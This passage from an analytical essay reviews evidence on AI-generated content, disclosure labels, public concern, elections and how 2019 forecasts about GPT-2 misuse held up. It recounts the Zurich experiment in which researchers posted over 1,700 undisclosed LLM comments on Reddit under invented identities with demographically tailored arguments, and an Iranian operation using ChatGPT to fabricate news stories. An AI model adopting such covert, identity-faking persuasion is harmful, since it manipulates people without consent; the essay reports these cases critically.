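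The wording of a label also matters, at least for images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-made pictures that fact-checkers or journalists had already found misleading. Labeling the picture as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and labeling it as manipulated lowered belief by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share or comment. Every post in these experiments was misleading, so the results can't show whether the labels would have harmed honest posts, as the labels in Altay and Gilardi's study did.

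In a small experiment reported by The Debrief, more than 400 people read science posts, some with a note that AI had produced them. The note made false posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. This result is surprising, and the larger experiments above don't show it.

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on warnings against disputed stories, in which people gave more credence to stories without a warning, even after the researchers had explained how they chose which ones to mark. If AI labels work the same way, patchy labelling could make unlabelled slop look more trustworthy. Labelling is patchiest for text. The rules Meta announced at the start of December 2026 require labels on realistic AI-made images, video and audio (Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift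 Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*), but not on written posts.

The same paper on faces describes an experiment in which researchers led by Maurice Jakesch showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and said that AI had written some or all of them. Participants trusted a host less when the profile was called AI-written, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Readers of the web now expect a mixture, so an author whose text is suspected of being machine-written probably loses more trust than they would if everyone used a chatbot.

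*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. Molnar also found a clear penalty for disclosure. This gives people a reason to keep quiet about using AI, and the people who reported bugs to curl soon stopped admitting to it. A label that relies on honesty will mostly mark the work of honest people, who may also be the ones who checked what the model wrote.

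### The unannounced experiment on Reddit

Participants in all these studies knew they were in an experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid that problem on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Posters award a point called a delta to commenters who succeed, so the deltas provide a record of persuasion.

From late 2024 until early 2025, the researchers posed as ordinary members and posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Their false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first had a model guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, so they could tailor the argument to that person. They told the moderators only after they had finished, and the moderators told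 the community in April 2025.

According to a draft of the results, the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The moderators and many members objected that nobody had agreed to take part, that the community's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and that inventing a history of sexual violence to win an argument is manipulation. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

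The numbers therefore never went through review, and they would be hard to interpret even if they had. The researchers assigned posts at random to different kinds of AI comment, but took the human rate from ordinary members' comments. Many of those were quick remarks or questions, whereas every AI comment was written to persuade. The invented life stories may also account for much of the persuasive effect, and a person could have made up such stories too. A delta also records only what someone says at the time, on a forum where people go to have their minds changed.

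The experiment is better evidence about whether people recognize machine-written text. Reddit said its own systems had caught many of the accounts, but the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, not from members who had noticed something odd. This fits the laboratory results, in which people rarely suspect a machine unless someone raises the possibility.

### What people say in surveys

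Surveys find a great deal of worry. For *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (2025), Yan, Morrow and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults in August 2023 how concerned they were "that AI could be used to spread misinformation" during the 2024 presidential election. The polling company filled quotas that roughly matched the population, so the sample wasn't random. In total, 83.4% were concerned (44.6% very and 38.8% somewhat), 9.5% weren't concerned at all, and 7.1% didn't know.

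The question is about something that almost anyone would agree could happen. It has no answer for people who expect AI misinformation to circulate but make little difference. Combining "somewhat" and "very" concerned also gives the most alarming total available, and those who were very concerned were a minority.

Only about a third of respondents had tried a generative AI tool, and those who had were no more or less concerned than the rest. People who followed news about AI more often were more concerned. The odds of being concerned were also 1.47 times as high among people who got that news from television, and this link was strongest among people over 65. Worried people may watch more news about what worries them, so the survey can't show that television caused the concern. But it suggests that many respondents were reporting what they had heard rather than their own experience.

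Four in five people had this worry, but what they feared turned out to be hard to find. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects didn't happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Both had argued before those elections that the fears were overblown, so they aren't neutral judges, and an effect on the result is only one kind of harm.

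People's reports of what they have already seen are not much more reliable. *Information Disorder and Fact-Checking*, a set of research notes, summarizes a 2026 study by Hourigan in which people kept digital diaries of the misinformation they saw. Only 9% of the claims they flagged were objectively false, and much of what annoyed them was clickbait from mainstream outlets. Three in four Americans in Dolezal and colleagues' survey said that AI was bringing them more false information. If they use "false" as loosely as the diarists used "misinformation", some of them were probably complaining about low quality or misleading headlines. Such complaints may describe slop quite well, but they don't measure how much false information people see.

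The worry may still do harm. Tulin and colleagues found that people who said they had never heard of generative AI had 1.33 times the odds of calling news false compared with others. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay showing that people are better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true. If people reject true stories more often than they believe false ones, more suspicion makes that mistake even more common.

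### Where words and behaviour part

What people say about trust often doesn't predict what they do. Gallegos and colleagues' participants believed the label, but the message still persuaded them. Spearing and colleagues' participants said they trusted AI less, but still relied on the misleading article in their reasoning. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study of news articles with detailed notes on how the publisher had used AI, who had checked the work and who was accountable. Participants said they preferred detailed notes, and the notes led more of them to check the sources. But the notes also lowered people's trust in the news and the number who subscribed.

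Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. They then measured demand directly by recording interest in the outlet's newsletter. On average, the kind of picture made little difference. Many participants couldn't remember where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated.

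People's beliefs about the picture mattered more than whether it was AI-made. Those who thought it was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and rated the outlet lower, even when the photograph was real. Labels reduced this penalty slightly but did little to correct mistaken beliefs. The researchers couldn't assign beliefs at random, though, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to think its pictures were fake. If part of the effect is causal, honest publishers lose demand because other people's AI images have made readers suspicious, much as sellers of good used cars get lower prices because buyers fear lemons. Average demand hardly changed in this experiment because readers who thought the picture was real were correspondingly more interested in the outlet.

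## The early predictions checked against the record

In a June 2024 AI newsletter, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it announced GPT-2, reviewed the misuses the company had listed in 2019, such as misleading news, impersonation and spam. Clark concluded that all of them had happened, but that most had needed much better models, had come years later than expected, and had mattered less than OpenAI feared. Clark thought the most disruptive use of language models was one OpenAI hadn't listed, low-grade content that people produced for money.

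Clark blames this on OpenAI's staff having asked themselves what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few organizations have OpenAI's skill and money, so few could have behaved that way. Misuse became common only when anyone could type a request into a web page. Solaiman and colleagues had warned about such an interface in OpenAI's 2019 report. Clark had also told a journalist that year that someone might fill the internet with "coherent nonsense", so he foresaw the result better than he now remembers, though not that the people responsible would mostly be trying to earn a little advertising money.

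Clark concludes that people who understand a technology can predict what will happen, but not when, how much or how badly. This is a little generous to forecasters, because OpenAI's list had no dates or quantities, and later events could therefore confirm it but never refute it. Clark also admits that OpenAI did too few experiments. For instance, it warned about impersonation without testing whether GPT-2 could impersonate anyone.

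Some people now think OpenAI was right. On 9 June 2026 AbuAssar (2026), in *GPT-2*, linked to an old account of the affair on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter wrote that "in hindsight, they were entirely correct", because easily produced text that readers can't tell from human writing had done enormous social damage. Another listed slop, students' homework, job interviews and mass email as examples. Others called the 2019 warning a marketing trick and said the same of Anthropic's recent warnings about its model Mythos. One argued that easily produced content would have increased anyway, as more people got mobile internet and platforms began paying for posts. These comments come from people who chose to post, so they don't show how common each view is.

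### Elections since 2024

Researchers could test the fear of political deception early, because nearly half the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024. Simon and Altay argue that AI mattered much less in those elections than familiar influences such as politicians' willingness to lie, mainly because voters are hard to persuade by any means. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaigning in US general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

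Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that Britain's Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Incidents included automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice, which reached up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire.

The field experiments tested advertisements and canvassers, so they can't show how well a chatbot persuades. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in Nature that tested this directly. More than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The scale measured how warmly people rated a candidate, so the change doesn't mean that 3.9% of them switched sides.

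In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that the best models can change people's minds. He cites a study by Britain's AI Security Institute that found models persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information, and that some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate. But he still expects little effect on elections, partly because the researchers paid people to talk to the models. He now worries more that governments, parties and news organizations will lose people's trust by using AI carelessly.

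Some voters consult AI without being paid to. Before the November 2026 US midterms, Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cited a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race. Twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary, though only 1% called AI their most credible source. Groups on the left and the right now study how chatbots describe candidates, and at least one recommends ways to change the descriptions. Unlike the chatbot in the Nature experiment, these chatbots aren't built to favour one side. But campaigns have the same reason as marketers to publish pages for machines to read.

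Political advertisers also used AI far more in 2026 than two years earlier. According to Xinhua, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle. The project considers the new figure too low because AI is hard to spot. But $137 million is less than 1% of the $15 billion that Simon and Altay give for spending in the whole 2024 cycle. The experiments they cite also suggest that most political advertising has little effect.

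A case from October 2026 is closer to what OpenAI feared in 2019. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. They had used ChatGPT to write the stories and invent seven reporters. Some legitimate outlets published the work, which gave the operatives an existing audience. Simon and Altay argue that propagandists struggle to reach people, but that argument is weaker when legitimate outlets publish the propaganda.

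It is too early to say how any of this affected the midterms. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective AI is. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce what people already read and do, with larger effects where it lets groups with few resources produce material they couldn't afford before, and where states control how developers build the models. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) gives the example of a foreign intelligence service whose staff don't speak the target country's language well. Simon and Altay's conclusion about 2024 still looks right, but it gives limited guidance on elections in which voters consult chatbots.

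Simon and Altay also argue that alarm itself does harm, since voters who believe that AI decides elections may reject a fair result. But they concede in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (2025) that overreacting to AI's risks may do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

### Ninety percent by 2026

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a report on deepfakes. It cited unnamed experts who expected that by 2026 "as much as 90 percent" of the material online "may be synthetically generated" (quoted in beSpacific). Pierznik (2022), in *We're all dinosaurs and the asteroid is already in sight*, noted that the report drew on other books and articles. Europol was therefore repeating an estimate, and the quoted sentence doesn't include how it was made.

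The wording makes the forecast hard to refute. "As much as" and "may" allow any share from zero to 90%. Europol defined synthetic media as media generated or manipulated using AI, which could include a holiday photograph sharpened by a phone. It is also unclear whether the forecast covers everything online or only new content.

Most people who repeated Europol's number took it to mean that AI would soon make nearly everything online. For text, that was wrong. The highest broad count is Graphite's 50%, and it covers only new English articles. The one figure close to 90%, from Ahrefs, counts every high-ranking page with any AI text. Europol was writing mainly about fake images, audio and video, for which the forecast could be closer to the truth. The number still circulates. UTS (2026), an article published by the University of Technology Sydney in September 2026, lists Europol's report among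 its references, next to Graphite's counts.

### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo made a much more detailed forecast in August 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. For this imagined history, *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

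In the story, Russia and others use language models to produce far more propaganda, and by 2024 AI-driven astroturfing boosts much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit. Political campaigns train models on polling results, so that the models learn which articles shift opinion. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, which belong to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Each has its own censorship and propaganda, and most people stay in one.

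Kokotajlo was right about a lot of the technology, including the arrival of AI assistants that browse the web and work for long periods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* counts AI propaganda among the few things he got wrong. Kokotajlo mostly agrees, and told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that he had "basically missed this". He had assumed that technology companies would keep taking sides in politics and that their opponents would build a separate internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several other companies became more neutral.

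Kokotajlo is less sure about the bots. He told Collier that he had "huge error bars", and that AI propaganda might be negligible or might be as influential as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Bot farm operators don't publish their results, and platforms seldom share theirs. He admitted that he reads Reddit and Twitter comments to find out what ordinary people think, although he knows bots could easily mislead him.

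The story also describes companies using language models to generate many versions of a headline or paragraph and keeping whichever gets the most attention. Kokotajlo was less worried about this commercial use, writing that it "wouldn't be so bad if this was merely used to sell stuff".

### The forecasts graded

The table lists the main claims from 2019 and the two later forecasts, with a grade for each. "Held in part" means a claim was right about some places or kinds of text and wrong about others, or that only part of it came true.

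| Claim | Author | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one or two years, models would be good enough for disinformation | Jack Clark | In 2020 readers could hardly tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones | Held |
| Machine-written prose could flood the web | Jeremy Howard | Half of new English articles and about a quarter of all pages contain it | Held |
| It would drown out all other speech | Jeremy Howard | People still write most of what ranks in search, but some magazines and forums were overwhelmed | Held in part |
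| Nobody could filter it | Jeremy Howard | Ranking, account checks and good detectors stop a lot of it, but short comments are hard to judge | Held in part |
| Fake posts would flood Reddit and create false agreement | Eric Zelikman | Detectors flag few comments there, but miss short ones, and the effect on opinion is unknown | Undecided |
| Sites would feel pressure to verify that users are people | Eric Zelikman | Reddit has moved this way, while others have chosen different remedies | Held in part |
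| Wording would give models away less, so platforms would rely on behaviour | Solaiman and colleagues | Platforms do look for groups of accounts, but the best detectors have improved | Held in part |
| People would learn scepticism, and fakes would lose their power | Hugh Zhang | People have become more suspicious but not better at telling true from false | Held in part |
| Governments would be the likeliest to misuse it, to influence foreign elections | Jeremy Howard | Governments have tried, but most known operations want money | Failed |
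| People can make fake news without AI, so AI adds little | Richard Socher | This fits the 2024 elections but not the growth of slop | Held in part |
| Others would soon copy GPT-2, so secrecy was futile | OpenAI's critics | Two students copied it in six months | Held |
| Models are the best detectors of their own text, so secrecy mainly hurts defenders | Vanya Cohen | A model that can't write text detected GPT-2's output better than GPT-2 did | Failed |
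| Up to 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026 | Europol, citing experts | The highest broad count of text is 50%, for new articles only | Failed |
| AI propaganda would dominate political discussion and split the internet | Daniel Kokotajlo | The split didn't happen, and the influence of bots is uncertain | Failed |

The three claims that held are all about what people could do with the technology. Most of the claims that failed are about what people would choose to do, or how much they would do it, which fits Clark's lesson. Cohen's failed claim is an exception because it was technical. These are the best-known and most specific claims, not a random sample, so the tally doesn't measure how well either side forecasts in general.

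Several verdicts depend on how literally one reads the claim. Howard said that machine-written prose would drown out "all other speech", and it hasn't. But it can drown out particular people. One commenter in AbuAssar's thread, a photographer, had more or less stopped posting on Instagram because AI images got 10,000 likes where a real photograph got 100. When the photographer worked hard to capture unusual weather, viewers said the pictures were AI-made. This is one person's account, but it shows that creators may stop posting because nobody sees their work or because viewers don't believe it is real. Counts of posts don't separate these two pressures.

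Howard's claim that machine-written text would be impossible to filter was wrong for long articles and partly right for comments. The moderators of r/changemyview didn't notice more than 1,700 machine-written comments until the researchers who had posted them disclosed it. Even where filters work, they take people's time. Neil Clarke, the editor of Clarkesworld, still reads every suspicious story himself.

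Zelikman predicted that sites would settle on accounts that are verified but still anonymous. In May 2025, after the r/changemyview experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, described almost exactly this compromise, writing that the site would need to know whether a user was human but never wanted to know the user's name. Age-verification laws pushed Reddit in the same direction, so machine-written posts weren't the only cause. Others who were short of time chose quicker remedies. Clarkesworld closed its submissions for a few weeks, and curl stopped paying for reports.

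Zhang was right that people would become more sceptical, but he expected this to protect them from fakes. Tulin and colleagues' warning made people doubt true news as well, which doesn't help his argument.

### Deception and ordinary commerce

Most of the warnings in 2019 were about people who set out to deceive. OpenAI gave "malicious applications" as its reason for withholding GPT-2. Most of those who dismissed the warnings also focused on deceivers, arguing for different reasons that AI would help them very little. These arguments have mostly held up for political falsehoods, but they barely apply to a padded recipe page or a false bug report from someone who trusted a chatbot.

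Known cases suggest that commercial and careless text is the much larger category. The coordinated accounts that researchers found on the Japanese-language part of X were mostly commercial, and the YouTube channels that published war news did so for views. But these cases are a biased sample, because propagandists try to avoid being recognized, while content farms have to be easy to find. OpenAI caught the Iranian operatives because they used ChatGPT, and it couldn't have seen them if they had run a freely available model on their own computers.

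Counts of all machine-written text are a better test, because they don't depend on anyone guessing a motive. The text isn't concentrated where people argue about politics, which is where we would expect it if most of it were covert persuasion. On r/politics the flagged share of longer comments did not exceed 1.3% in any month up to the end of 2024. In 2026 the share was highest on LinkedIn, where people mostly post under their own names to promote themselves or their businesses. On the web, the share is about five times as high at commercial addresses as at government ones. These counts leave out short comments, which a propagandist would be likely to write, but the differences are large.

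The counts support the pattern for quantity but not necessarily for harm. A few hundred comments in the right discussion could influence more people than a million pages that hardly anyone opens, but nobody has measured the influence of either well enough to compare them.

Commerce and deception are also harder to separate than people assumed in the 2019 debate. Supplement sellers on TikTok invented doctors, and some content farms invented authors. OpenAI was right to expect fake people and fake expertise, and its list included spam, but its main mistake was about their purpose. The security reports that curl received in 2026 deceived nobody and were usually correct, yet they still overloaded the people who had to check them. The 2019 debate was about whether readers would believe false text, so its participants could hardly have predicted this problem.

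This helps explain why Howard's warnings about volume have proved more accurate than his guess about foreign governments. Sorting through a large volume of text takes much the same effort whether the writers are spies, marketers or well-meaning strangers. It also explains why the dismissals seemed stronger in 2024 than they do now. They were about elections, but the people with the most to complain about were editors, moderators and authors.

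### Whether slop vindicates withholding GPT-2

Commenters who say OpenAI was right mostly point to harms that GPT-2 didn't cause. OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, and for the next three years anyone could download it. Detectors find almost no machine-written text on web pages from that period. They might miss some of GPT-2's output, since developers train them mainly on newer models. But GPT-2 often repeated itself or wandered off topic, and readers would probably have noticed large amounts of its text. If three years of public access to GPT-2 didn't put much slop on the web, withholding it for nine months can't have prevented much.

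Slop needed better models and an interface anyone could use, and OpenAI itself supplied the interface with ChatGPT. If the growth of slop is an argument for restricting anything, it is an argument for restricting ChatGPT. It is much less certain that this would have worked. A competitor might have launched something similar within months, and by June 2024, as Willison notes, people could freely download models much larger than GPT-2.

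Part of Clark's own case against the policy is that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper this quickly. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculates that it would have cost about $250 in 2024. At that rate, the price halved about every eight months. Willison puts the 2024 cost lower, at around $20.

That is a good argument against trying to keep a model secret forever, but OpenAI only wanted time. In 2019, Howard understood the company to fear that a larger model could do harm before the wider community had time to consider it. So the policy should be judged partly by how people used the time. Researchers built detectors, but most of the people who later had to deal with slop were not part of the discussion. Clarke designed his filter only after he had closed submissions, and Stack Overflow wrote its ban in the week after ChatGPT appeared.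 The warning had come almost four years earlier, but it had reached them, if at all, as headlines about robots and fake news.

Clark also suspects that the secrecy led more people to copy GPT-2, because some of them wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Connor Leahy, the student in Munich, did announce his copy as an act of defiance. That motive seems less likely for Salesforce and the other laboratories that built similar models in 2019, since they had their own reasons to work on the technology. The secrecy has also added to public distrust, and several people in AbuAssar's thread now treat any laboratory's claim that a model is dangerous as advertising, which will make a justified warning harder to believe.

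The best defence of the policy is that it was a reasonable precaution when OpenAI adopted it, whether or not slop later appeared. In February 2019 nobody knew what the public would do with a fluent text generator, and a nine-month delay did most people very little harm. One commenter in the thread makes this argument, calling the decision premature but the attitude right, because it is hard to tell in advance which model will be too dangerous.

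Clark still stands by one recommendation OpenAI made in 2019, that governments systematically monitor how AI spreads and affects society. In 2026, counts of machine-written text come mostly from universities, Pew Research Center, and companies that sell detectors or marketing, and few of these organizations can see what people read.
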